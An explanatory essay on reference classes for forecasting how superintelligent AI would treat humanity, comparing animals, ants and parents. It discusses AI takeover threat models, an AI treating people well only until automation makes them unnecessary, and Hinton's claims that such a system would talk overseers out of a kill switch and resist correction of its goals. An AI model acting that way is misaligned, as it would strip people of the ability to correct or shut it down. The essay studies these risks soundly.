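# Choosing a reference class for how superior agents treat weaker ones

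## What a reference class is and why the choice of one matters here

To predict how superintelligent AI (AI that outperforms humans at practically every intellectual task) would treat humanity, people usually look to how humans treat other animals. Other relations between a stronger and a weaker party could also serve as guides. Parents are far stronger than their infants and mostly look after them. States can crush any one citizen but often protect them. European empires seized the land and labour of peoples on other continents, and *Homo sapiens* outlasted the Neanderthals. Reasoning from how humans treat cattle leads to the opposite prediction from reasoning from how parents treat children, even if the facts about both are right.

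AI systems would be the stronger party and humanity the weaker one. People disagree about which older relation between stronger and weaker parties this one would resemble in the ways that matter. Philosophers of probability have worked on this kind of disagreement since the nineteenth century.

### Forecasting from similar cases

A reference class is a set of past cases that a forecaster considers similar enough to a new case to help predict its outcome. The base rate is the share of cases in the class that had a given outcome. If thirty of the last hundred restaurants to open in a city closed within a year, the base rate of closure is 30 per cent, which is a reasonable first guess at the next restaurant's chance of closing within a year. Forecasting this way is called taking the outside view. The inside view works from the details of the case itself, such as the restaurant's chef, street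 and rent.

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman gives a well-known example in *Beware the ‘inside view’*. In the 1970s he assembled a team to write a textbook on judgment and decision making for Israeli high schools. After about a year of weekly meetings, he asked everyone to write down privately how long the finished draft would take. The guesses clustered around two years, and all fell between one and a half and two and a half. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curriculum development, how similar teams had fared after reaching the same stage. Fox's own guess had been as hopeful as the rest, but he now realized that about 40 per cent of those teams had never finished and that the others had taken seven to ten years. He also rated Kahneman's team slightly below average. The book took another eight years, and the education ministry never used it.

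The forecaster starts from the base rate and adjusts it for whatever else he knows, as Fox did when he ranked the team against the others. Kahneman calls the close match between the forecast and the eight years a fluke, and he defends the outside view only “if the reference class is properly chosen”. That condition was easy to meet in the textbook case, because Fox knew several teams that had set out to do the same job and it was easy to tell whether a team had produced a textbook. AI has no precedent that close, and it is unclear even what to count as a case. Humans and animals might be one case, or one case per species, and that choice alone changes the base rate.

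A forecaster can also take the inside view of AI, reasoning from how developers train their systems and how those systems behave. Precedents then serve as a starting point or a check. Kahneman's sense of "inside view" and "outside view" is the one that matters for precedents. According to EA Forum's *Inside vs. outside view*, people also use the terms for other contrasts, such as the one between a person's own reasoning and a view that takes account of other people's disagreement.

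### The consumptive Englishman

In a famous example, the Victorian logician John Venn supposed that a stay in Madeira harms nine out of ten Englishmen but benefits nine out of ten people with tuberculosis. John Smith, an Englishman with tuberculosis, must decide whether to go. Both statistics are correct, but his chance of harm is nine in ten if he is counted among Englishmen and at most one in ten if he is counted among people with tuberculosis.

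The two figures do not settle the rate of harm among consumptive Englishmen like Smith, or even necessarily pull it towards the middle. Suppose there are 1,000 Englishmen, of whom 50 are consumptive, and 1,000 consumptives, of whom the same 50 are English, and count everyone who does not benefit as harmed. Madeira harms 900 of the Englishmen and 100 of the consumptives. It could harm all 50 English consumptives, along with 850 other Englishmen and 50 foreign consumptives. It could also harm none of the 50, and instead harm 900 other Englishmen and 100 foreign consumptives. The rate of harm in Smith's own group could therefore be 100 per cent, zero, or anything between, with no error in either table.

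This is the reference class problem. One case belongs to many classes with different outcome frequencies, and the frequencies don't determine which class to use. When the classes are nested (men, men of fifty, miners of fifty), Venn advised using the narrowest one with enough records. That advice does not apply to Smith, because the classes of Englishmen and consumptives only overlap. Venn said that in practice he would trust the table for consumptives, because the state of a man's lungs probably has more to do with his health than his birthplace does. He admitted that this judgment does not come from the tables. He thought the only rational plan was to compile a separate table for consumptive Englishmen.

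Nobody can compile the corresponding table for AI, because systems far more capable than humans have no track record. Such a system would belong both to the class of agents far more capable than their neighbours and to the class of things that people built for their own purposes. If its developers trained it on human writing, as they train today's systems, it would also belong to the class of minds shaped by human culture. Suppose that agents far more capable than their neighbours have a dreadful record and that minds shaped by human culture have a tolerable one. Both records could be accurate no matter how the systems that belong to both classes behaved.

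Venn also noted that if an insurer published separate prices for Englishmen and consumptives, consumptive Englishmen who had read both lists would all insure as consumptives for the lower price. People who argue about AI can similarly choose the class that suits them. Forecasters call it reference class tennis when each side answers the other's class with one that favours its own conclusion.

Venn held that probability concerns only frequencies in a series of cases, so one might hope to escape the problem by understanding probability in some other way. In 2007 the philosopher Alan Hájek argued that the other main interpretations meet versions of it too:

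- On the classical interpretation, a probability is the proportion of equally possible outcomes that favour an event, and the figure depends on how one divides up the possibilities.
- On the logical interpretation, it is the degree to which evidence supports a hypothesis, and the figure depends on which evidence one puts in.
- On the propensity interpretation, it is the tendency of a physical set-up to produce a result, and one event falls under many descriptions of the set-up.
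- Subjectivists take probability to be a person's degree of belief. Those who want beliefs to answer to something outside the believer, such as observed frequencies, must still choose which frequencies.

A subjectivist who asks only that a person's beliefs cohere with one another avoids the problem but has very little advice to give. Hájek calls such accounts "no-theory" theories because they leave it unclear why anyone should let probability guide action.

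Hájek also divides the problem in two. The metaphysical part asks what Smith's probability of harm really is. Hájek thinks this problem disappears because probability is always conditional on something. Smith has one probability of harm given that he is English and another given that he is consumptive, but no further probability that is his alone. The epistemological part remains, because Smith must either book a passage or stay at home, and he needs to know which conditional probability to act on. A person who wants to know what to expect from superintelligent AI is in the same position.

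Doctors face the same difficulty. Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, rejects the suggestion that they can avoid it by treating probabilities as degrees of belief about the individual patient, because they must still decide which objective considerations should fix the belief. Statistical tools can reduce the problem for someone who makes many predictions at once, according to *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, but they cannot solve it for an individual case. The arrival of superhuman AI is an individual case, so these tools would not solve the problem here.

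### What an analogy is for

Many comparisons between AI and animals or children are not forecasts, so the people who make them don't need to defend a reference class. Some are only meant to explain an idea, and they succeed if the listener grasps it. For example, someone who likens AI to cigarettes may just want to convey the idea of a technology that could do more harm than good. *Analogy bank for AI safety* works through this example at length.

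A comparison can also show that an outcome is possible. A single well-attested exception refutes the claim that stronger parties always destroy weaker ones, and a single cruelty by an intelligent species refutes the claim that great intelligence brings kindness. It does not matter how the case was found or how many others point the other way.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes similarly modest use of what he and others call the second species argument, that humans dominate other animals through superior abilities, so AI with superior abilities would dominate humans. In his short version, the premise is that artificial general intelligences would be like a second advanced species on earth, more powerful than humans, and the conclusion is “That's scary.” He immediately adds that this is “very far from airtight logic”, and he values it as an intuition pump, a picture that gets people to take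 a worry seriously.

*Analogy bank for AI safety* says that people who use analogies to establish a base rate, as evidence of how likely an outcome is, “assume the burden of covering the reference class”. For example, someone might claim that AI will probably treat humans as humans treat chickens, because that is how the strong treat the weak. That is a claim about the strong and the weak in general, so they also need to account for how people treat pets and infants and how conquerors treat conquered provinces, or explain why they left those cases out.

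Philosophers of science make much the same distinction between two meanings of "plausible", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) calls modal and probabilistic. In the modal sense, a plausible hypothesis has passed a first screening and deserves investigation. In the probabilistic sense, it has earned some degree of rational belief. In 1785 Thomas Reid observed that the other planets circle the sun as the earth does, that they turn on their axes and that several have moons, and concluded it was "not unreasonable" to think them inhabited. These similarities justified investigating the idea but were a poor basis for estimating its probability. By contrast, engineers can predict the stresses in a planned structure from water running through a model made of pipes, because similar equations govern both. The precedents for AI are much closer to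 Reid's planets. Reid's successors could at least observe Mars through telescopes, but nobody can observe how systems that outclass humanity treat it until such systems exist.

In conversation, people mix the different uses together. The psychologist Dedre Gentner writes in *Analogy* (2025) that analogies invite people to project inferences from one case onto the other. A listener who accepts chimpanzees as an illustration of humanity's position may also expect humanity to share the chimpanzees' fate, though nobody has argued that it will.

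### Control and treatment

Precedents also tend to combine two outcomes. AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk* sets out the second species argument in steps. Humans control the world, and have driven other species extinct, primarily because of their superior cognitive abilities. If another "species" with still better abilities appears, humans will no longer decide what happens, and most of what could have been good about the future will disappear. The last step is that AI will be that species.

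The middle step combines the prediction that the stronger party will gain control with the prediction that it will use that control in a way that ruins things for the weaker party. Evidence for the first prediction is not by itself evidence for the second. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* collects objections to both. Elephants are much more intelligent than beetles, yet it is not clear that they have dominated beetles, which casts doubt on the step from intelligence to control. Powerful countries arguably control weaker ones today without wiping them out, and most colonized countries eventually gained independence. These examples cast doubt on the step from control to ruin.

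The chance that AI systems gain control and the chance that they treat humanity terribly once they have it need separate estimates. To use invented figures, if the first is 80 per cent and the second is 25 per cent, the chance of both is 20 per cent. If the second is 90 per cent instead, the chance of both is 72 per cent. A forecaster cannot choose between 25 and 90 per cent using only a record of who gained control, however complete, because those with control may still treat the weaker side well. Parents, for example, have almost total control over a newborn, and most newborns do well.

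Treatment is a matter of degree. A stronger party may exterminate a weaker one, force it to work, ignore it, accidentally destroy its home, or protect it. Two people who study the same record can report different base rates of bad treatment because one counts only extermination and the other counts every loss of freedom.

### Questions to ask of each precedent

Venn preferred to classify a person by the state of their lungs rather than their birthplace because he had some idea of what makes people ill. We can take the same approach here by looking at why the stronger party behaved as it did and asking whether that reason would hold for AI. Five questions help with this.

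- How large is the capability gap, and in what? The stronger party may be ahead in intelligence, in technology or in organization, and these come apart. Human dominance over other species plausibly owes more to culture and artifacts than to the wits of individual humans, which is another of the objections in *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*. Colonizers had no better brains than the people they colonized.
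- Does the stronger party need the weaker one? Dependence is how much it needs the weaker party's labour, consent or survival to get what it wants. The kind of need matters as well as the amount: a farmer needs his cattle alive, but only for a time.
- Where did the stronger party's motives come from? Parental affection has a long evolutionary history, and an official's restraint may come from law or upbringing. An AI system's motives would come from its training. If a precedent turned out well because of a motive that AI has no particular reason to share, it offers little comfort.
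- Can the weaker party resist, leave or bargain?
- Are the stronger parties rivals of one another? Rivals may bid for the weaker party's help, or trample it while they fight. Since competing firms and governments build AI, the systems may have one another to deal with as well as humanity.

In the eighteenth century, David Hume imagined rational creatures living among humans but so much weaker in body and mind that they could never resist or make anyone feel their resentment. In a passage quoted in Ivana Zagorac's *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable*, he wrote that humans would be bound “by the laws of humanity” to give these creatures “gentle usage”, but would not, properly speaking, be under any restraint of justice towards them. *Hume on Resentment* draws out his reason, which was that society presupposes a degree of equality. Humans might command the creatures and the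 creatures might obey, but the two would not form a society, and human compassion would be the only check on human will.

If Hume was right, the less the weaker party can do for itself, the more its fate depends on what the stronger party happens to care about, so the answers to two of the questions are linked. But his creatures were imaginary, and he qualified the conclusion with "I think". Infants, livestock and conquered peoples are real cases we can check it against.

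## Humans and other animals

Most animals are in roughly the position of Hume's imaginary creatures because they cannot resist humans for long or bargain with them. People who use animals as the precedent for AI usually have some form of the second species argument in mind.

### The second species argument

The first premise in AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* is that humans hold a unique position in nature: when people and other animals want the same land, people tend to get their way because they are more cognitively capable. The rest of the argument describes AI as a "species" more capable than humans.

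Conflicts over land show how little hostility the argument requires. A farmer who drains a marsh may have nothing against frogs.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, uses the term "gorilla problem" for the question of whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy among much more intelligent machines. In a passage in *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024), he recalls that the gorillas' ancestors accidentally gave rise to the lineage that led to humans, and that gorillas now have "essentially no future beyond that which we deign to allow". The philosopher Nick Bostrom had already compared humanity's prospects with those of gorillas in a book summarized in the Oxford Martin School's *Superintelligence* (2014), adding that humans have one advantage, the first move. Both comparisons are about whose decisions matter, so they would hold even for gorillas in a perfectly run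 reserve.

Richard Ngo (2020), in *AGI safety from first principles*, replaced the loose comparison with four claims that people can examine one at a time. He argues that, without a concerted effort to prevent it, there is a significant chance that:

- people will build AIs much more intelligent than themselves;
- those AIs will be autonomous agents pursuing large-scale goals;
- their goals will conflict with what people want;
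- they will gain control of humanity's future.

Ngo is most confident that AI will be more intelligent than humans and least confident that it will be autonomous and pursue large-scale goals. He also notes that humans owe their success to a relentless drive to survive and thrive as well as to their intelligence. An AI system without such a drive might surpass people at everything and still leave them in charge, so it matters whether the comparison with animals rests on an unstated assumption that AI would have human drives.

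In *Homo Deus*, his book about humanity's future, the historian Yuval Noah Harari advises readers who wonder how super-intelligent cyborgs might treat ordinary humans to start with how humans treat animals. He admits that the analogy is imperfect but, in the passage as Quotewise reproduces it, calls it “the best archetype we can actually observe rather than just imagine”. Cyborgs would be upgraded humans, so they might keep human appetites and habits that an AI system need not share.

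spiked's hostile review of *Homo Deus* (2016) attributes Harari's confidence to his being an “evangelical vegan”, but his diet has no bearing on whether he is right. A better objection is that people can also observe how parents and empires treat those weaker than themselves. To choose humans' treatment of animals as the reference class instead, Harari has to hold that a large gap in intelligence matters more than anything else about the relationship.

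### What people do with animals

Farmers raise billions of chickens and pigs a year, keep many of them in close confinement, and slaughter them young. Pet owners feed and house their dogs and cats, pay vets to treat them, and decide whether they may breed. Humans affect wild animals mostly indirectly, by replacing forests with plantations or catching the fish that the animals eat. But people kill rats and locusts deliberately, and for centuries governments paid hunters a bounty for each dead wolf.

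*The global biomass of wild mammals* (Greenspoon et al., 2023) estimates that the world's livestock weigh about 630 million tonnes, all wild land mammals about 20 million, and whales, seals and other marine mammals about 40 million. Livestock therefore make up roughly nine-tenths of the weight of all nonhuman mammals.

Even among gorillas, populations have fared differently. Between 2015 and 2018, conservationists counted 1,063 mountain gorillas. In the Virunga mountains, one of the two places where they live, the count had risen from about 250 in 1981 to 604, thanks to rangers, vets and money from tourism. Western lowland gorillas are far more numerous, but their numbers have kept falling because of hunting and Ebola.

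A base rate of bad treatment depends heavily on what is counted, as the chicken shows. In a count of species, the chicken and the mountain gorilla are one entry each, and the chicken is a success because people have carried it to every continent except Antarctica. Extinction is also fairly rare by this count. Of roughly 6,500 mammal species, biologists have recorded the loss of fewer than a hundred since 1500, although about a quarter of the surviving species are threatened.

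If we count individual animals, there are more than twenty billion chickens and only about a thousand mountain gorillas, so confinement and early slaughter become ordinary outcomes. If we measure welfare instead, we have to judge how well each life goes, and if the lives of farmed chickens are bad, their huge numbers make the record worse. But these counts don't show whether six weeks in a crowded shed is worse than never hatching, or whether a wild sparrow that starves in its first winter fares any better.

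Someone worried about human extinction should look at whether species survive, while someone who wants to know what life under superintelligent AI would be like should look at welfare. Humanity could survive as a species and still fare terribly, as chickens arguably have.

How people treat an animal seems to depend more on what they want from it than on how intelligent it is. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) gives the example of pigs, which people farm in cramped cages because they like bacon, without any wish to enslave the species. It also suggests that the wider the gap in intelligence, the more indifferent the stronger party may be, and that superintelligent beings might clear away a city as people clear away an anthill to build a motorway.

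The example of the pigs fits the record well, but the claim about the intelligence gap does not. Pigs are probably about as clever as dogs, yet people treat them very differently. Chimpanzees are far closer to humans than sparrows are, yet they have lost much of their forest while sparrows nest under people's roofs. Because the same gap in intelligence can lead to such different treatment, someone who compares humanity to chimpanzees will expect a different future from someone who compares it to golden retrievers. To choose between these comparisons, a forecaster would need to know the AI systems' goals and whether people would help or hinder them.

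### Whether intelligence explains human control

The claim that people control other animals because they are cleverer has drawn several objections. One is that this control comes mostly from culture. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, notes that a single human with no education and no help would plausibly fare worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. People run the world with tools, techniques and institutions that they inherited from others. Harari himself stresses that shared beliefs, such as belief in money or nations, let large numbers of strangers cooperate. A *Book Review* of *Homo Deus* replies that chimpanzees have simple traditions too, but concedes that modern humans may have passed a point beyond which such skills bring exponential returns.

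If culture explains human control, it matters whether AI systems could have their own culture, and there is little reason to think they couldn't. Developers already train them on a large part of what humanity has written. Ngo expects copying, cultural learning and self-improvement among many AI systems to be important on the way to superintelligence, and Carlsmith observes that non-human agents can also form groups and use technology. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* includes coordination in its version of the premise, which attributes human dominance to “superior cognitive and coordination abilities”.

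However, the objection does show that humanity starts from a stronger position than gorillas did. An AI system cleverer than any one person would still face billions of people with armies, laws and laboratories, none of which gorillas had.

Another objection is that greater intelligence does not generally bring control over less intelligent animals. Elephants never dominated beetles, and Carlsmith makes the same point with chimpanzees, which are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to them. A defender of the argument can answer that intelligence brings control only above some threshold, perhaps the level needed for language and technology, which humans crossed and elephants did not. That may be right, but only one living species has crossed it, so we can't tell from the record whether going far past the threshold would bring a second change as large as the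 first.

It is also unclear which abilities the argument is about. AI Impacts mentions the pocket calculator, which is better than any human at arithmetic but doesn't dominate anyone. The abilities that win conflicts over land presumably include planning, persuasion, invention and organization. An AI system could be superhuman at mathematics for years before it became superhuman at those.

*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a *Noema* essay by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, denies that superior intelligence determines which species drives another to extinction. Its main example is the Late Devonian period, more than 350 million years ago, when plants diversified rapidly and changed the atmosphere, which scientists believe helped cause a mass extinction. Three-quarters of all species disappeared, and many of them were probably more intelligent than plants.

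*Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (Klotz, 2026) adds that intelligence has not helped lineages last. Horseshoe crabs have survived for more than 450 million years, about 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens*, and clever species have been no more likely than others to survive mass extinctions. Klotz suspects general intelligence is the only survival strategy that threatens the species using it.

These facts show that a species can destroy others without intelligence and that intelligence doesn't guarantee a long future. To refute the second species argument, they would have to show that a less intelligent species is safe from a more intelligent one, which they don't. Klotz accepts that intelligence gives humans extraordinary power over their surroundings. The horseshoe crab has outlived most other species, but drug companies now catch it and drain some of its blood to test injections for contamination.

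The Devonian plants are not reassuring either. They changed the conditions that other species needed, and animals died even though the plants had no plans and neither hunted nor competed with them. An AI system that covered the land with power stations and factories could do the same to people without any ill will towards them.

### How long AI would need people

Richards and colleagues' second argument is about dependence. They say that one species drives another extinct by competing with it for resources, hunting or over-consuming it, or altering its climate or habitat, and they find that AI is doing none of these to humans. People supply AI systems with energy, raw materials, chips and networks, and the systems could not maintain themselves without this help. A superintelligent system would presumably notice this dependence and try to preserve humanity, which would be as basic to its existence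 as oxygen-producing plants are to ours. Richards and colleagues therefore think that AI and humans are much more likely to evolve towards mutual benefit than towards competition.

The comparison with plants is less reassuring than its proponents suggest. Humans cannot live without plants, yet they routinely clear forests, because they need enough plants but don't need any particular forest. An AI system that relied on people to run mines and power stations would likewise need some workers, but not all eight billion people, and it would not need to leave any of them free. Dependence protects the weaker party from extinction more than from bad treatment. Cattle, for example, are in no danger of extinction but are often treated badly.

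The protection is also temporary. Richards and colleagues concede that if mining, shipping, power generation, chip-making and data centre construction were fully automated, a superintelligent system might decide that humans were unnecessary or a drain on resources. They expect full automation to take a long time, because robotics advances more slowly than software, and they see each major step towards it as a chance for people to intervene.

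The steps may be hard to refuse. A company automates a mine to save on labour, and it has no reason to think of the miners as a safeguard for humanity. Horses went through a similar change. The United States had more than twenty million horses and mules around 1915 and about three million by 1960, after cars, lorries and tractors had taken over their work. The population fell because owners stopped replacing their animals, without anyone setting out to exterminate them.

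Unlike the horses that tractors replaced, people can see automation coming, and they can vote and make laws. But an AI system could see it coming too. If it needed people only until factories could run without them, it would have good reason to treat them well in the meantime. Decades of peaceful cooperation would then be weak evidence about what would happen afterwards. The argument from dependence gives a fairly strong reason not to expect human extinction while AI needs human labour, but almost no reason once it doesn't.

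### Why people don't trade with ants

People who hope that powerful AI would trade with humanity often hear in reply that humans don't trade with ants. The implied explanation is that ants have nothing worth buying, and that if they did, people could just take it. Katja Grace (2023), who is also the main author of AI Impacts' page on the second species argument, thinks this explanation is wrong.

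Ants could do many jobs that people would pay for, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, searching for leaks and chasing other insects off crops. Grace does a rough calculation for sweeping a floor. A colony of a million ants eats about two kilograms of food a day, which would cost around $3 in sugar, so $5 a day might be an attractive wage. Human cleaners cost around $35 an hour. From the speed at which meat ants strip a carcass, she estimates that a colony could carry off about 70 grams a day, and she guesses that the crumbs on the floor of a small cafeteria weigh less than 50 grams.

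People can't get this work by force, because they can only kill the ants and take their dirt. Both sides would gain from a deal, but Grace says they never make one because people cannot communicate with ants, either to say what they want or to offer something in return. A single ant may also lack the memory to keep a promise it made five minutes ago. If ants could understand even that they would get a plate of honey in the garden for leaving the house, people would not have to poison them.

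AI systems can communicate with people, so this obstacle would not exist between AI and humanity. Grace argues that humans could strike useful bargains with a superintelligent system even if they could never follow some of its thoughts, because such bargains don't require the stronger party's most advanced ideas. For example, ants would benefit a lot if we could tell them, “Go over there and we won't kill you.”

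Grace shows that the ant comparison is a poor argument for the conclusion people usually draw from it. It is harder to say how much hope this leaves, because people control even animals they can communicate with. A shepherd can tell a dog what to do, and the dog understands that food follows good work. The shepherd still owns the dog, decides what it is fed, and can have it put down. If a breed doesn't suit people, breeders change it. The ability to take instructions makes an animal useful, but usefulness has not given any animal much control over how people treat it.

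Trade would also depend on what people had to sell. Grace concedes that ants can do many things humans can't, while AI systems may eventually do everything humans can. She adds that AI could become very powerful before that happens, so people might keep some niche uses for a while.

Two parties can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at every task, because the better one saves time by leaving some tasks to the other. Economists call this the principle of comparative advantage. It rests on the assumption that each side keeps what it has. A powerful AI system could instead take the land, energy and materials that people live on and put machines there. It would gain more from trading with a town than from ignoring it, but it might gain even more from replacing it. Whether it did would depend on how hard the townspeople could make it and whether the system cared about them.

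### Animals did not design humans

Gorillas and chimpanzees had no say in what humans turned out to be like. Carlsmith considers this more important than the puzzle about mice, because humans evolved through a process that chimpanzees did not deliberately steer, whereas people will control many aspects of how they build AI systems and what powers they give them. This control is the first move that Bostrom mentioned. The second species argument includes no case in which the weaker party chose the stronger party's motives, so it provides no evidence about how well such a choice would work.

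How much this helps depends on how much control the developers have. They set up a training process that adjusts an enormous network until it performs well, rather than writing a modern AI system's behaviour line by line, and nobody fully understands the resulting network. Carlsmith himself calls it a further question whether people's control will be good enough. He finds the comparison with evolution sobering, since natural selection favoured humans who left descendants but produced people who use contraception.

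Dog breeding is a more hopeful example of shaping another creature's motives. Over thousands of years, breeders turned wolves into animals that mostly like people. But the breeders were always stronger than the dogs, and they could get rid of a dangerous puppy and try again. AI developers are in that position with weak systems and might lose it with strong ones.

In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer supposes that ants were somehow able to align humans with the ants' interests, meaning that humans do what the ants themselves would want. He assumes that the method works and asks whether the ants would be happy with the result. Each of his seven scenarios is written as a memoir by an ant-aligned human.

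In the first case, the humans build bridges for the ants and spear anteaters, but they never study anything, so they can do nothing when a disease wipes out colonies. In the second, the humans get satisfaction from killing anteaters near an ant colony, so they cover much of the land with anteater farms to supply animals they can release beside the ants and kill. The ants could not have foreseen this or understood an explanation of it.

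The next three memoirs add restrictions that might prevent such disasters. In one, the humans can do research in their spare time but must keep helping in the old ways. In another, they can only give the ants information, and in the third, they can only act in ways the ants would recognize. Colonies collapse from a fungus in all three. The humans who can only give information can't explain infection to the ants. Those limited to recognizable actions lead sick ants away from the nest but aren't allowed to develop an antifungal.

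In the sixth memoir, the humans may do anything except alter the ants or their hills. They fill other planets with laboratories devoted to the ants' safety, while the ants stay on Earth without knowing what a planet is. In the last memoir, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences tries to work out what ants would want if they could understand what humans understand. It decides to send some ants off at close to the speed of light. Conitzer doubts there is any fact about what ants would want in such a case, since an ant that understood the choice would no longer be much like an ant.

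Several of the memoirs correspond to real proposals for AI, such as systems that only answer questions, or systems that are unsure what people want and learn it from people's behaviour. Conitzer concludes that many current approaches seem inadequate for aligning AI that is to humans roughly as humans are to ants. He does not think the problem is hopeless or the approaches worthless. He suspects many researchers have more modest systems in mind, such as ones that far exceed people in speed or engineering but not in everything.

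Conitzer's standard for success is high. Most of the seven scenarios are kinder than what real people do when they pour boiling water on ants' nests. Someone who mainly wanted humanity to survive in comfort might settle for the sixth, and Conitzer allows that some would. So the chance to shape the stronger party could greatly improve the weaker party's prospects, even if it never produced a result he would call satisfactory.

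The thought experiment also depends on ants being unable to understand anything humans tell them. Most patients could not explain how an antibiotic works, but they can ask the doctor what it will do and find out later whether it did. People could deal with a far more intelligent AI system in a similar way, provided it told them the truth and they could understand the outcomes, if not the methods.

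## Parents and children

Conitzer simply assumed that his ants could make humans want what ants want. Human infants already have guardians who are roughly like those humans. A newborn cannot feed itself, run away or say what is wrong, yet the adults around it usually rearrange their lives to keep it alive. Natural selection gave adults the motives to do this, and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton wants AI developers to deliberately give AI similar ones.

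### Hinton's proposal

Hinton shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on artificial neural networks, the technology behind today's AI. At the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he said that people would not be able to keep much smarter systems submissive. He expected capable AI agents to adopt the subgoals of staying alive and getting more control. As Egan reported in *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive*, he proposed building "maternal instincts" into AI models so that they would still care about people after overtaking them. He called a mother and her baby “the only model we have” of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one. He said it wasn't clear to him how to build in such instincts technically.

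At the same conference, Hinton warned that AI systems might control people as easily as an adult can bribe a three-year-old with candy. The adult has the power in both of his examples, and only the adult's motives differ.

Hinton gave a fuller version in an interview that Zhao published as *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover* (2025). He said evolution put a huge amount of work into letting the baby control the mother. She can't bear the sound of its crying, her hormones reward her for being nice to it, and she genuinely cares about it. An AI system could rewrite its own code to remove such motives, but he thinks it wouldn't want to, just as most mothers would refuse to switch off their maternal instincts because they know the baby would suffer. If one AI "mother" did turn against people, he expects only other AI mothers could restrain it.

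Hinton repeated the proposal through 2026. At a conference in Toronto he called it "the best I can do here, so far", according to BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI that it's our mother*. In October he told the Starmus science festival in Tenerife that people should think of AI systems as their mothers, not their "ridiculous assistants", as ABC Color's *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (2026) reported in Spanish. In the same talk he said that humans think they are cleverer than chickens and so give them no rights. He seems to treat humans' record with animals as a warning about what happens by default, and motherly AI as a design that could prevent it.

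His argument about self-modification is reasonable but limited. An agent considering a change to its goals will judge it by its current goals, so a system that cares about people has a reason to go on caring. But a system that cares in a slightly wrong way would have the same reason not to change. If it wanted people to be calm, for example, it would resist a correction that allowed them to be upset.

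### Whether mothers and babies are the only case

Hinton's "only" matters because it tells developers which relation to copy, and there are other candidates.

Some of them depend on what "control" means. A baby's cry gets its mother out of bed, but the baby doesn't decide where the family lives or which medicine it takes. It directs her attention, and she then acts from her own motives. If directing another creature's behaviour counts as control, parasites control hosts that don't care about them. *Toxoplasma gondii*, a single-celled organism that reproduces in cats, makes infected rats less afraid of the smell of cats.

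Pet cats are a closer match. *The Cry Embedded within the Purr* (McComb et al., 2009) found that some hungry cats add a high-pitched component to their purr, similar in frequency to a baby's cry. Listeners rated these purrs as more urgent and less pleasant than ordinary ones. Cats therefore seem to get some of their food by triggering a response that evolved for infants, which supports Hinton's view of where the control comes from. But cats, like dogs, have little control over the rest of their treatment.

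Trustees look after the property of children who cannot manage it themselves. The law gives these children much of the protection that affection provides in a family. The child actor Jackie Coogan earned several million dollars in the 1920s, and his mother and stepfather spent nearly all of it. After he sued them, California passed a law in 1939 that let courts set aside part of a child performer's earnings. So a court can protect a child whose own mother does not. But judges are as capable as the trustees they supervise, and no human court would be as capable as a superintelligent system. Other AI systems might be, and Hinton gives the same answer to the problem of a rogue mother.

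Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, has pointed to leaders and their advisers. Futurism quotes him saying that political, business and military leaders often have staff and advisers smarter than themselves and don't feel threatened by them. But these leaders can dismiss an adviser and ask another for a second opinion, and the advisers are usually smarter in only a few subjects. Hinton doubts that anyone could dismiss a superintelligent adviser. He told Zhao that a kill switch would fail because the system would talk the person in charge out of using it.

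Mothers and babies are an unusual case among relationships between stronger and weaker agents. The capability gap is enormous, and the baby has nothing to trade and no labour the parent needs. Hume thought that compassion would be the only check on how people treated creatures far weaker than themselves. For most infants, that check is enough. Gopnik (2023), in *Caregiving in Philosophy, Biology & Political Economy*, argues that care typically grows out of close personal relationships and does not fit "social contract" accounts of cooperation. It is unclear whether an AI system could have anything like a close relationship with eight billion people.

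### Why parents care

In 1964 the biologist William Hamilton worked out when natural selection favours helping a relative at one's own expense. A gene that inclines an animal to help will spread if

rB > C

where B is the benefit to the recipient and C is the cost to the helper, both in numbers of offspring. The relatedness, r, is roughly the chance that a gene in one of them has a copy in the other through recent common descent. It is 1/2 between parent and child, 1/2 on average between full siblings, and 1/8 between first cousins.

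Suppose a bird can drive a hawk away from a chick. The risk reduces her later offspring by one on average, while the chick gains three offspring it would not otherwise have lived to produce. If the chick is hers, rB is 1/2 × 3 = 1.5, which is more than the one she loses, so selection favours the behaviour. If the chick is her cousin, rB is 1/8 × 3 = 0.375, and selection opposes it. If they are unrelated, rB is zero however much the chick would gain.

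A mother bird doesn't calculate the benefits of raising her young. Natural selection left her with an urge to protect and feed whatever is begging in her nest, because in the past that was nearly always her own chick. Cuckoos exploit this urge by laying eggs in other birds' nests, and a reed warbler will go on feeding a cuckoo chick several times its own size.

Parents and children also want different amounts of care, as Robert Trivers showed in *Parent-Offspring Conflict* (1974). Let B now be the benefit to a child of a little more care, and C the loss in other children the parent could have raised instead. The parent is equally related to all of them, so selection favours parents who stop when B < C. The child is fully related to itself but shares only half its genes, on average, with a full sibling, so C counts half as much for the child, and selection favours children who demand care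 until B < C/2.

In an invented example, each extra month of breastfeeding reduces the mother's expected number of later children by 0.06, because it delays her next pregnancy. At twelve months, another month adds 0.06 to the current child's chance of survival, but at eighteen months it adds only 0.03. The mother does best if breastfeeding stops at twelve months, and the child does best if it continues until eighteen. They are in conflict for the six months in between, and Trivers used this kind of conflict to explain why young mammals protest at weaning.

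Hinton is right that evolution gave babies ways to influence their mothers, but it also gave mothers ways to resist. The biologist David Haig has described such a contest during pregnancy. The placenta releases hormones that keep more sugar in the mother's blood, where the fetus can draw on it, and the mother's body responds by producing more insulin.

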